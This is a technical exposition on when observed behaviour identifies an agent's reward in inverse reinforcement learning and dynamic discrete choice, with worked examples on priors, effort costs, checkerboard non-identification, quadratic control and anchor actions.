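On this reading, the choice of penalty depends on what we believe about the agent. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states have negligible rewards. For a task with a goal, they suggest a distribution with most of its weight near the lowest and highest possible rewards. For an adventure game, they use a prior under which neighbouring situations probably have similar rewards, since it hardly matters whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure.

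But evidence cannot correct the prior among rewards that predict the same behaviour. In the two-state example, a Gaussian prior with σ = 1 gives the least-squares reward 2.6 times the density of "switching costs 1.386". The ratio is still 2.6 after a million observations, because every observation is equally likely under both rewards. With σ = 10 the ratio is 1.01, so the observer's confidence in her answer comes entirely from the σ she chose at the start.

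A uniform prior over rewards carries information, even when the observer has no idea what the agent wants. Suppose that all four rewards in the two-state example are equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and that the agent has no entropy cost and always takes the best action. Staying put in both states is one of four policies, but it is best for only about 3 per cent of such rewards. Unless staying in A and staying in B give almost the same reward, the agent does better by moving to the state where staying gives more and remaining there.

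Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, identify this bias in the general case. They construct priors that make each policy equally likely, then average over a bounded set of the rewards that fit, and they give an explicit formula for this average. This is a reasonable way to be neutral about behaviour, but it makes the prior depend on the environment in which the observer happened to watch the agent. Such a prior is hard to accept as a belief about what she wants.

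### The most probable reward or the average one

Even with a prior, the observer must still decide which reward to report. The mean reward has the smallest expected squared error, and Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for it also has the smallest expected loss. Choi and Kim object that this policy can contradict the observed behaviour.

In their example, five places stand in a row, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns her to the left end. Her best policy is to keep trying to move right. The most probable reward reproduced this policy, but the mean reward made it better to stay at the left end, even with priors centred on the two true rewards. If the observer had excluded every reward that did not fit her policy, the mean would have fitted too,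 since the average of two fitting rewards also fits. But Ramachandran and Amir's formula allows for mistakes by the agent, so it gives some weight to rewards that don't fit, and including these produced a mean that didn't fit either.

Choi and Kim also measured how much a correct prior helps. They divided a grid of 576 squares into 36 regions, drew a reward weight for each region from a Gaussian distribution, and gave the learner ten demonstrations of 50 steps. The most probable weights had an error of 4.45 with a uniform prior and 0.83 with the true Gaussian prior. This improvement in the inferred reward made almost no difference to how well the resulting policies performed. Compared with the demonstrator's policy, they lost 0.13 with the uniform prior and 0.16 with the Gaussian prior.

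In fact the estimated weights may have come almost entirely from the prior. When each of the 576 squares had its own weight, the error with the Gaussian prior was 2.40. The paper gives the variance of the weights as 0.1, but if 0.1 was really the standard deviation, guessing zero for every weight without looking at any behaviour would also give an error of 2.4. With 1,024 weights, the same guess would give an error of 3.2, and the reported error is 3.17.

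### Rewards that seldom change

Behaviour can contradict some priors. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study agents that have an entropy cost and a deadline, and that may want different things at different times. For example, an agent might explore, look for water when it gets thirsty, then head home. If the reward can change at every step, the observer can choose a new function of the state for each step, which makes the reward even more ambiguous. The researchers therefore look for the reward that changes as few times as possible.

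Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each interval for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the behaviour, then marking a change and starting a new interval. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes and that the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof doesn't guarantee that the reward found for each interval is the agent's actual reward, and where several rewards fit an interval, the algorithm may pick any of them.

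The observer can't check the size of a reward, but can check whether it is constant over time, because one reward then has to explain the agent's choices at many different distances from the deadline. This is why behaviour before a deadline could identify an unchanging reward up to a constant. But the method needs accurate probabilities. On a grid of 25 squares with five true changes, it found all five from the exact policy or from eight million demonstrations. It found 3.5 on average from one million demonstrations, and only 1.1 from 200,000. With less data, the preference for few changes leads the method to miss real ones.

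Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards built from a few unknown features, such as being at home or near water, whose weights drift over time. If each column of a table holds the rewards at one moment, the table's rank is the number of features needed. Minimising rank is hard, so they instead minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values. It substitutes for rank in the same way that the sum of absolute values substitutes for the number of nonzero entries.

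They inferred such a reward on an open grid and used it on grids with barriers or with squares that tended to trap the agent. They scored each policy by the log-likelihood it gave to trajectories from the true best policy. With barriers, the inferred reward scored −1.252, close to the −1.250 of the true reward, while two earlier methods scored −1.324 and −1.355. The researchers had built the true reward from two features, so the test supports the method when its prior is true but doesn't show that people's rewards have few features.

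### Comparison with a poor baseline

A selection rule can also compare the demonstrators with a poor baseline, such as random behaviour. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far she falls short of the best policy. The researchers keep every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. A constant reward always meets this condition, so to exclude it they select the reward that maximises the gap between the demonstrators' average return and the baseline's.

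The rule removes indifference well, but it doesn't remove potential shaping, which shifts every policy's return equally. In the two-state example, the agent earns 0.416 more per step than someone who chooses at random under every reward that fits. Kim and colleagues also require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. This can break some ties, but the result then depends on the choice of scale rather than on anything the agent did. They acknowledge that more than one reward may maximise the gap.

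They guarantee that if the demonstrators together cover enough of the task, the truly best policy is close to optimal under every surviving reward, even if no single demonstrator is close to optimal. In one test, each demonstrator knew about only one of 20 shortcuts on a grid. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the truly best policy's shortfall under the selected reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while its shortfall under the reward from a maximum-entropy method stayed near 0.55. A constant reward would have given a shortfall of zero, so the result is informative only because the selection rule excludes such rewards.

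A second test does not have this weakness. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model on demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. They checked how often the model scored a correct answer above one with a mistake. A constant reward would give 50 per cent. With demonstrators for all five tools, their method reached 75 per cent, and the maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent over the different numbers of demonstrators. Both tests used the tasks that the demonstrators were doing, so neither measures transfer to new ones.

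### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

An observer can also avoid choosing a single reward. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) start from how the observer intends to use the reward, such as to plan a route or predict a preference. For each possible decision, they calculate the loss under every reward that fits the data, and they choose the decision whose largest loss is smallest.

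Suppose she wants to know how the immediate reward for switching from A compares with that for staying there, which determines what the agent does behind the jammed door. If no reward can exceed 2 in size, the difference can be anywhere between −3.28 and 0.51 among the rewards that fit. The robust answer is the midpoint, −1.386, with an error of at most 1.89. Least squares gives the same answer, but the robust method also shows that the agent might try to switch anywhere from 4 to 62 per cent of the time. If rewards can be as large as 10, the midpoint stays the same but the possible error grows to 9.47, and without a limit on rewards the error has no bound.

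Lazzati and Metelli give an algorithm for estimating how much an agent prefers one policy to another. In their illustration, a simulated driver values three kinds of object on the road, and the learner has six pieces of information about her preferences. Her true preference for one policy over another is 0.39, but the rewards consistent with this information give values from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.20, which is off by at most 0.82. A learner who picked an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by 1.64 without knowing it. With enough data, the algorithm's loss exceeds the smallest achievable worst-case loss by no more than a chosen margin, provided at least one reward strictly satisfies all the constraints.

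If the observer must report a whole reward, the robust choice may lie outside the set of rewards that fit, depending on how she measures loss. She would then act on a reward she knows the agent doesn't have, because it is the safest compromise between those the agent might have. The approach can also be too cautious. In their later paper, Lazzati and Metelli add that the robust policy for a new environment is generally hard to compute, and that it is unclear what bias the limit on rewards introduces.

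### When a selection rule is worth using

The best argument for a penalty is that it selects a single reward, which changes only slightly when the observer's estimates change slightly. In the two-state example, the least-squares reward for staying is half the log odds of staying. If the observer's estimate of the probability of staying moves from 0.80 to 0.81, the reward moves from 0.693 to 0.725. Without the penalty, two runs of the same program on the same data could return rewards that differ by 10 or more. A researcher who wants reproducible results has good reason to prefer a rule for choosing the reward, even an arbitrary one.

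A rule is also enough for imitation in an unchanged environment, where Abbeel and Ng's method already worked without the expert's true reward.

To treat the selected reward as the agent's own, the observer needs evidence for the prior that is independent of the behaviour she is trying to explain. She might have measured the rewards of many similar agents by offering them gambles, so that the prior describes how common each reward is. Or she might know that a game awards points only for treasure. If the player wants points, most of the player's rewards really are zero, and the observer also knows which way of writing the reward makes them zero. A general preference for simple explanations provides neither kind of evidence, and it is even less reliable when the observer must also infer how the agent plans.

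## A known effort cost with a reward on states only

An observer who knows the cost of effort can tell from a single push on a cart how much the push was worth to the person. In one engineering model, the same reasoning works for long sequences of decisions. This model is the strongest case for the idea that a cost term can reveal a reward, because in many environments each policy fits only one reward, up to a constant.

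### Paying to depart from a baseline

In the model of Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, the agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. If she makes no effort, she moves from state s to state s′ with probability p(s′|s). They call these probabilities the passive dynamics, and they are her baseline behaviour. She can replace them with any other probabilities π(s′|s), except that she can never go where the baseline never goes. At each step she pays

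q(s) + Σ π(s′|s) log [π(s′|s)/p(s′|s)].

The first term is the cost of being in state s, which the observer wants to infer. It is the negative of a reward that depends only on the state. The second term is the agent's effort cost, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of her behaviour from the baseline. The entropy cost is the special case in which the baseline is random choice.

Suppose a woman is either at home or at a café at each step. If she makes no effort, a coin toss decides where she will be next. Her effort cost is then zero, and it rises as she increases her probability of being at the café above one half.

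Todorov (2014), in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, shows that this cost agrees with the squared-command cost of motor control for a limb with Gaussian noise, though the two look quite different. Without a push, a hand's position a moment later is normally distributed around its current position, with standard deviation σ. A push shifts the mean of that distribution by u. The divergence between the two distributions is u²/(2σ²), so if σ is 1 cm, a shift of 2 cm costs 2 and a shift of 4 cm costs 8.

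### From the policy to the cost

Let v(s) be the lowest total discounted cost the agent can expect from s onward. Dvijotham and Todorov define the desirability of a state as z(s) = exp(−γv(s)), which is high where future costs are low. Bellman's equation, written for costs, is

v(s) = q(s) + min over π of Σ π(s′|s) { log [π(s′|s)/p(s′|s)] + γv(s′) }.

Since γv(s′) is −log z(s′), the expression in braces equals log [π(s′|s)/(p(s′|s)z(s′))]. Let G(s) = Σ p(s′|s)z(s′), the average desirability of the next state under the baseline. The sum is then the divergence of π from the distribution p(s′|s)z(s′)/G(s), minus log G(s). A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. So the best policy and its cost are

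π(s′|s) = p(s′|s)z(s′)/G(s) and v(s) = q(s) − log G(s).

The agent follows her baseline but gives more probability to desirable states. In a task that ends and has no discounting, the second formula becomes z(s) = exp(−q(s))G(s). This equation is linear in z, so engineers call such problems linearly solvable.

The observer knows π and p and wants q. She can run the formulas backwards:

1. Divide the observed policy by the baseline. For two states s′ and s″ that the agent can reach from the same s, G(s) cancels, and the ratio of the two results is z(s′)/z(s″).
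2. Take the logarithm of that ratio and divide by γ. This gives v(s″) − v(s′).
3. Once v is known, compute q(s) = v(s) + log G(s).

Suppose the woman ends 80 per cent of her steps at the café, wherever she starts them, and γ = 0.9. Dividing her step probabilities by the baseline gives 1.6 for the café and 0.4 for home, so the café is four times as desirable, and v(home) − v(café) is (log 4)/0.9, or 1.54. G is the same in both places because she has the same options in each, so the cost per step must be 1.54 higher at home than at the café. If she ended 95 per cent of her steps at the café, the difference would be 3.27.

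Only a constant remains undetermined, because adding the same amount to q everywhere doesn't change any ratio. In a task that ends and has no discounting, behaviour determines even that constant, since a constant added to v cancels in the third step. But if the reward could also depend on the action, an observer who knew the agent's entropy cost could still choose any number for each state.

### What the recovery assumes

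The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent minimises exactly this total, and her effort cost has this form and weight.
- The observer knows the baseline and the discount factor.
- Apart from effort, the cost of a step depends only on the current state, so the agent doesn't care how she leaves it.
- The agent can bring about any mixture of next states that the baseline allows.
- The observer has seen enough behaviour in every state to know the policy.

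The weight of the effort cost is harder to justify than it looks. In the formula u²/(2σ²), a steadier hand has a smaller σ, so the same shift has a higher cost. In the two-finger example, by contrast, noise made the unsteady finger more costly to use. Dvijotham and Todorov concede that their link between noise and effort is unusual, but reply that rescaling q can compensate for it. This works for one level of noise, but not for two muscles that differ in steadiness, because no single change of scale can correct both.

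Some behaviour contradicts the model. If the baseline is a coin toss, the policy formula gives the woman the same chance of being at the café next whether she starts there or at home. If she actually stays put 80 per cent of the time in both places, no state cost can explain her behaviour. Cao and colleagues give a general test for agents with an entropy cost. A reward on states alone can explain a policy only if a certain system of linear equations has a solution. The system has one equation for each state-action pair but only one unknown for each state, so most policies fail the test.

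Dvijotham and Todorov's fastest algorithm would not reveal this to the observer. It finds the v that makes the observed steps most probable, which is a convex problem with no false minima. The likelihood depends only on how often the agent arrives in each state and how often she leaves it, not on which departure led to which arrival. The woman who stays put arrives at both places equally often, so the fitted v would imply that she is indifferent between them and stays only half the time. To notice the error, the observer has to compare this prediction with the observed steps.

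Even when the model fits, the cost it attributes to effort may not come from effort. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that an agent with an entropy cost behaves exactly like one without that cost whose payoffs for each action fluctuate at random, following a particular distribution. No record of states and actions can distinguish the two. In the coin-toss example, the inferred state cost is 1.54 under either explanation. But an observer who correctly infers how much the woman prefers the café could still be wrong to think that getting there takes any effort.

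### Tests on a grid and a pendulum

Dvijotham and Todorov first tested their method on a simulated agent that did not quite fit their model. It moved around a grid with obstacles using ordinary actions, each of which aimed at one neighbouring square, diagonals included, and succeeded 90 per cent of the time. The cost depended only on the square, and the discount factor was 0.5. They took the baseline to be an equal chance of moving to each neighbour, and gave the algorithm the optimal agent's exact visit frequencies, as if it had unlimited data.

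The new method inferred a policy that cost 6 per cent more than the optimal one on a grid of size 9, and 0.3 per cent more on a grid of size 40. Two earlier algorithms, including Abbeel and Ng's, recovered the policy exactly but did not produce a cost function. Ng and Russell's rule produced one, but its value function was quite different from the true one, whereas the new method's was very similar.

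The small percentages measure only how well the inferred policy does in the environment where the agent was observed, and a wrong cost function can do just as well there as the right one. The close match between the value functions is better evidence, though it comes from agents that always chose the best action for a cost on states. The authors also say that a good result isn't guaranteed when they translate an ordinary problem into their model, which they can do only if the cost of each action is known and the number of actions equals the number of possible next states.

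On a problem that does fit the model, balancing a pendulum upright, the algorithm recovered the policy almost exactly. Its average cost was 13.06, compared with 41.15 for Abbeel and Ng's method, which used only ten possible pushes to save computing time. Given 12,000 observed steps of a swinging pendulum, the algorithm did poorly when it estimated a separate value for every state, but well when it built the value function from ten smooth bumps with adjustable positions and shapes. Even when the answer is unique in theory, an estimate from finite data can be poor unless the observer assumes some smoothness.

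### Costs that hide on a checkerboard

In some environments, a policy in this model does not uniquely determine the cost and value functions, although Dvijotham and Todorov write that both "are uniquely defined given the policy". The counterexample below is not in their paper, but it follows directly from their formulas.

The first step of the recovery compares two states only if the agent can reach both in one move from the same state. On a checkerboard where each move goes one square up, down, left or right, the agent always lands on a square of the other colour. She never chooses between a black square and a white one, so her behaviour cannot show which colour she prefers.

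Given any cost function that fits an agent's behaviour, we can construct another by lowering v by d on every black square. When the agent is on a white square, this multiplies the desirability of every option by exp(γd), which cancels from her policy. When she is on a black square, the desirability of her options doesn't change. The third step of the recovery then gives a new q that is lower by d on black squares and higher by γd on white ones, and it fits her behaviour perfectly. Without discounting, the two changes are equal and opposite, and they cancel along any path because the colours alternate. Knowing that the goal has zero cost doesn't help if all the goals are on squares of one colour.

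Someone who moves over the board exactly as the baseline predicts may not care where she is. Or her reward may be 2 lower on black squares than on white ones. Both rewards produce the same behaviour because every second step lands on black whatever she does. If the rules change so that the baseline stands still with probability one half at each step, then with γ = 0.9 she still spends half her time on white squares if she is indifferent, but 86 per cent of it there if she dislikes black.

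The two cost functions differ by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. A known effort cost rules out most shaping, because the reward can no longer depend on where the agent goes next. Shaping remains possible only if Φ is the same in all the states the agent could enter from s. The woman could go to either place from home or from the café, so Φ must be equal in both, and shaping can only add a constant to the reward. On the checkerboard, Φ can have one value on black squares and another on white.

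Cao and colleagues state the general condition for agents with an entropy cost and a reward on states only. They call two states linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. If every move succeeds, or if the agent has enough different actions to control fully where it goes, its behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Kang states a version of the condition using a graph that joins states that can follow the same state. The graph has to be connected. A known baseline only adds a known term to each choice, so the condition also applies to Dvijotham and Todorov's agents. Their own grid allowed diagonal moves, which link squares of different colours.

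*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives a condition on the agent's routes through the whole environment, for agents with an entropy cost, moves that always succeed and a known deadline. When the agent can get from any state to any other and the deadline is long enough, an observer can identify the reward if and only if no whole number above 1 divides the length of every round trip. The condition fails on a checkerboard, where every round trip has an even length. If the agent can stand still on just one square, there is a round trip of length 1 and the condition holds.

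Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze should include a place where the mouse can stay still. This advice depends on the mouse having a deadline. Suppose a maze has a waiting room and a one-way tunnel that leads through two chambers and back to the waiting room, so a mouse that enters the first chamber always goes on to the second. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and no deadline, cheese worth 9 in the first chamber is equivalent to cheese worth 10 in the second, and we cannot tell from the mouse's choices which chamber holds the cheese. But if the mouse knows that the experiment is about to end, it may have time to reach only the first chamber, and we can then learn what that chamber is worth from whether the mouse enters.

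| | Kim and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ends at a known deadline | Never ends |
| Reward depends on | State and action | State only |
| Condition | Round trips have no common factor | All states are linked |
| Checkerboard | Not identified | Not identified |
| Checkerboard with one square to wait on | Identified | Identified |
| Waiting room and one-way tunnel | Identified | Not identified |

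When the agent can get from any state to any other, requiring linked states is stricter than requiring that round-trip lengths have no common divisor greater than 1. If every round trip had a length divisible by 3, for example, the states would fall into three groups that the agent visited in turn. Each state would lead into only one group, so the groups would not be linked.

### Quadratic costs and a moving hand

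Control engineers studied the same question in systems that change continuously. In the RAND memorandum *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) asked which criteria would make a given policy optimal, and solved some simple cases. A year later, Kalman asked whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from the optimal control law for a linear system.

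The one-dimensional case takes a few lines. Suppose that x is the distance from a target and that a push u changes x at the rate u. The agent minimises the total over time of Ax² + Bu². If she pushes back in proportion to the error, with u = −kx, the error shrinks exponentially at the rate k. From a starting error of x₀, the total cost is

(A + Bk²)x₀²/(2k),

which is lowest when k = √(A/B). The number k is her feedback gain. A gain of 3 shows that A is nine times B, and it shows nothing about the size of either. If the observer knows that B is 1, then A must be 9. The effort cost provides the unit in which she can measure everything else.

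Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar (2022), in *Nonuniqueness and Convergence to Equivalent Solutions in Observer-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do not assume that the observer knows this unit. They set it by giving one effort weight an arbitrary value, but setting one weight may not be enough. They point out that in the usual linear model of an aircraft, up-and-down motion is separate from sideways motion. All of a pilot's costs for one kind of motion, including effort, could then double without changing how she flies. An observer who knew the effort weights for both kinds of motion would not have this problem.

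An entropy cost can't replace a cost on pushing here, because it doesn't depend on how hard the agent pushes. Cao and colleagues' results imply that if each push simply adds to x, an agent with an entropy cost and a quadratic cost on x alone will always aim to remove the whole error in one step. If she aims to remove only half of it, no quadratic cost on x alone explains her behaviour, and she must also have a cost on hard pushes.

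A hand has a velocity as well as a position, and this brings back a hidden term. Consider a mass of 1 that moves along a line under a force u. Let x be its distance from the target and w its velocity, and let the cost at each moment be

4x² + 5w² + 2cxw + u².

The best force is u = −2x − 3w for every c. The observer can recover the other two weights from the gains, 2 and 3. The weight on position is the square of the first gain, 2² = 4, and the weight on velocity is the square of the second gain minus twice the first gain, 3² − 2·2 = 5. But c could be anything from −4.47 to 4.47, the range in which the cost of a state is never negative.

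This is because 2xw is the rate at which x² changes. Over a whole movement that ends at the target, 2cxw adds up to −cx₀², which depends only on where the hand started. This is potential shaping in continuous time. If the hand starts at rest at a distance of 1, the total cost is 6 − c, which is 2 when c is 4 and 10 when c is −4. When c is 4, the person likes approaching the target and dislikes moving away from it. When c is −4, she has the opposite tastes, but her hand moves the same way in both cases.

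This ambiguity often does no harm. If the mass doubles, the predicted gains become 2 and 3.61 for every value of c. But the ambiguity matters if the person becomes impatient and discounts future costs, say at a rate of 0.5 per unit of time. The hidden term then no longer cancels and acts like an extra weight of 0.5c on position, so the total weight on position is 6 if c is 4 and 2 if c is −4. A deadline that cuts the movement short has a similar effect, because the hand may not have reached the target when the costs stop.

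The checkerboard explains why the observer can recover the weight on velocity but not c. A push can change the hand's velocity in the next instant, but not yet its position. All the states the agent can reach in that instant therefore have the same position, just as all the squares within one step have the same colour. So Φ can be any function of position, and the observer cannot detect it from her pushes.

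Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, describe the general case for linear systems. The engineer chooses the effort weights, and their method looks for state weights that reproduce the expert's behaviour. If there are fewer independent controls than state variables, infinitely many sets of state weights fit. Limbs always have fewer, since each joint has an angle and a velocity but only one torque. In a linear model with a torque at every joint, the differences between these sets come from quadratic functions of the joint angles. That leaves 3 free numbers for a shoulder and an elbow, and 28 for an arm with seven joint angles.

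The recovery provides some check on the model. In the moving-mass example, gains of 2 and 1 would require a velocity weight of 1² − 2·2 = −3, meaning the person enjoys speed for its own sake, and no choice of c would change that. Nguyen and Dao face a similar difficulty, because some controllers that keep a system stable are not optimal for any standard quadratic cost. They add a term that multiplies the state by the command, so that the cost can fit these controllers as well. With this term, the effort of a push depends on where the limb is, and the observer no longer knows the effort cost in advance.

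A more realistic muscle model allows more hidden terms. Muscles take time to build up force, so a command changes the force first, then the velocity and then the position. Because the command can't immediately change velocity or position, Φ can depend on both. For example, Φ can be kinetic energy. If the muscles are the only source of force, the rate of change of kinetic energy is force times velocity, which is the rate at which the muscles do mechanical work. The work they do in speeding up the hand cancels the work they absorb in slowing it down, so a person who minded net mechanical work would reach for a cup the same way as one who didn't.

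## Knowing the payoff of one action

In dynamic discrete choice, economists infer payoffs from repeated choices among a few options. A founding work of the field is a 1987 paper by the economist John Rust, which inferred a bus company's costs from its decisions to keep running old engines or replace them. A new engine is expensive, but an old one costs more to run as its mileage grows. Economists in this field met the same ambiguity as researchers in inverse reinforcement learning. They usually address it by assuming that they know the reward for one action in every state, and they let the other rewards depend on the state and action in any way.

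### Taste shocks and entropy

People don't always do the same thing in the same state, although in theory an agent who always takes the best action would. Economists explain this variation with taste shocks, which are random parts of each action's payoff that the agent sees and the observer does not. The agent takes the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a), where Q(s,a) is the action's value without the shock and ε(a) is its current shock.

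The usual assumption is that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a shock below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The chance that all the sums Q(s,a) + ε(a) lie below x is then a product of such terms, which equals

exp(−e^(−x) Σ exp Q(s,a)).

So the largest sum also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted up by log Σ exp Q(s,a). That shift is the value of a state to an agent with an entropy cost and λ = 1. A similar calculation gives the same choice probabilities as that agent's, exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a).

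Rawat and Rust explain the entropy as the average shock to the action the agent chooses, measured from the shock's ordinary level. When she takes an action that she chooses with probability π, its shock is on average −log π above that level. For someone who stays 80 per cent of the time, the average is 0.22 when she stays and 1.61 when she switches, because it takes a large shock to make her switch. Her overall average is 0.50, the entropy of her choice. As economists, they find this explanation more plausible than one in which a person cares how unpredictable her own policy is.

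### Solving for the other rewards

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that fixing the reward for one action in each state leaves only one reward function that fits the behaviour. That action is called the anchor action. The proof, which Kang sets out in three steps, is short. With λ = 1, every reward that fits a policy has the form

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′).

Let a* be the anchor action and g(s) its known reward. Putting a* into the formula and rearranging gives

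v(s) = g(s) − log π(a*|s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a*) v(s′).

The observer knows every term in this equation except v. The equation describes the total discounted payoff of someone who always takes the anchor action and collects g(s) − log π(a*|s) each time. It is linear, with one unknown per state, and has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. The anchor's known payoff therefore determines the one number per state that the policy left free. Once the observer has v, the first formula gives the reward for every other action.

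In the example with states A and B, the agent stays with probability 0.8 and γ is 0.9. Suppose staying is the anchor, with reward 0 in both states. Then v = 0.223 + 0.9v, so v is 2.231 in both states, and the reward for switching is −1.609 + 2.231 − 0.9 × 2.231 = −1.386.

The anchor must be an action whose *total* reward is known, not just its effort or price. Staying put takes no effort in either A or B, but we can't assume its reward is zero in both, because B may be a nicer place to be. The observer also has to convert a known price into the units of the taste shocks, although zero is the same in any unit.

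Assuming a known payoff is often easier to justify when the action is leaving for good. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and others on serialised fiction, in which readers decide after each episode whether to continue. A reader who quits gets nothing from the story, now or later, so zero is a reasonable reward to assign to quitting.

Accounts differ on what Rust fixed. Kang says the anchor was replacement, with the price of a new engine taken as known. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, say Rust assumed that replacement costs the same at every mileage and that a new engine costs nothing to run, which was enough to determine the other costs. They add that any assumptions that narrow the possible rewards to one are equivalent to fixing the payoffs of some action in advance.

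### How an error in the anchor spreads

Suppose the reward for staying in B is 1, but the observer assumes it is 0. The correct value of B is then (1 + 0.223)/0.1 = 12.231, which is 10 higher than she thinks. She infers a reward of −1.386 for switching in both states, but the correct rewards are −10.386 in A and 8.614 in B. An error of 1 in the anchor therefore causes errors of 9 and 10 in the rewards she infers.

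The error grows because someone who always stays in B collects it at every step, and an error of 1 per step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would add up to 100. The problem still meets Hadamard's stability condition, since the answers change continuously with the anchor, but this helps little if the observer doesn't know the anchor to within a tenth of the error she can accept in the answers.

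An error that is the same in every state only adds a constant to the reward. The effect of any other error depends on how it differs between states and how long the anchor action keeps the agent where the error is. If the observer uses switching as the anchor and is wrong by 1 about its reward in B, the inferred rewards for staying move by only 0.47 in A and 0.53 in B. An agent that always switches spends half its time in each state wherever it starts, so the error raises both values almost equally.

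Quitting is even safer because nothing follows it. The equation for v then reduces to g(s) − log π(quit|s), and an error of 1 in B changes every other reward by at most 1.

Errors in the observed probabilities spread in the same way. If the agent takes the anchor action 1 per cent of the time and the observer estimates 2 per cent, the estimate's logarithm is off by 0.69, which has the same effect as an error of 0.69 in the anchor's reward. In the experiments of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), an earlier method that relied on an anchor action performed worse when people rarely took that action.

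### Fixing an average instead

Rawat and Rust report an alternative condition for cases with no obvious anchor. The observer needs to know some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* allows any known average g(s). If μ(a|s) is the known policy, averaging the formula for the reward gives another linear equation,

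v(s) = g(s) − Σ μ(a|s) log π(a|s) + γ Σ μ(a|s) p(s′|s,a) v(s′),

where the sums run over actions and next states. An anchor action is the special case in which μ always takes the same action in a given state.

In the two-state example, let μ be a coin toss with an average reward of zero. The inferred rewards are then 0.693 for staying and −0.693 for switching, which are also the rewards with the smallest sum of squares. An error of 1 in B's average changes no reward by more than 1.45. However, assuming that a coin toss is worth zero is no better justified than assuming that staying is.

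The average is more useful when someone has measured it. A hospital may have records of how patients in each condition fare under the usual mix of treatments, even if those records don't show which treatment each patient received. If the doctors are trying to improve that outcome, the recorded average is g and their own policy is μ.

### Predictions that survive a wrong anchor

Kang calls the anchor assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right about behaviour, because whatever the anchor, some reward will fit any policy that gives every action some probability. For the same reason, the observed choices can never show that the anchor is wrong. But an anchor of zero rules out the preferences of someone who enjoys staying in B more than in A, and the mistake can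 matter once anything changes.

The choice of anchor doesn't always matter. Two anchors lead to rewards that differ by potential shaping. If the observer adds the same known bonus to both rewards, the difference between them doesn't change, so they still predict the same behaviour. If she multiplies only one action's reward by 0.9 in both, the difference is usually no longer shaping, and the two can predict different behaviour. Changing the transition probabilities usually has the same effect, as the jammed door did in the two-state example.

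Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out which changes are safe when the observer makes no other assumptions about the form of the reward.

| Change | Does every anchor give the same prediction? |
|---|---|
| Adding known amounts to any rewards | Yes |
| Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number | Yes |
| Removing an action and changing nothing else | Yes |
| Multiplying the reward for one action only | No |
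| Giving one group of agents the payoffs of another | Only in special cases |
| Changing the transition probabilities or discount factor | Only in special cases |

In the two-state example, a bonus of 1 for switching from B raises the chance that the agent switches from 20 to 31 per cent, whether staying in B is worth 0 or 1. The anchor does matter when predicting the effect of a proportional change, such as cutting the cost of switching from B by a tenth. An observer who wrongly assumes that staying is worth 0 calculates that the reward for switching rises from −1.386 to −1.247, and predicts that the agent will switch 21 per cent of the time. With the correct value of 1, the reward for switching is 8.614, which is a benefit rather than a cost. Multiplying it by 0.9 makes switching less attractive, and the chance falls to 13 per cent.

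The choice of anchor also doesn't affect comparisons between policies, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. Starting from A, always staying is worth 13.86 more than always switching under either reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) uses this to put confidence intervals on such comparisons without choosing an anchor, by treating log π(a|s) as if it were the reward.

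### Firms and farms

Economists have studied the problem most closely in firms that enter and leave markets. A firm pays an entry cost to start and a fixed cost in each period it operates, and it receives a scrap value when it closes. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, show that a firm's choices determine only two combinations of these three quantities. Researchers commonly set the scrap value to zero. In the basic model, the entry cost they then report is actually the entry cost minus the scrap value. This difference is the part of the investment a firm could not get back, but a government subsidy that paid a share of the entry cost would apply to the whole entry cost.

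Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulate a similar firm with a discount factor of 0.95. All three models in the table fit its behaviour perfectly. The last three rows give the chance that an inactive firm enters when demand is low.

| | True model | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
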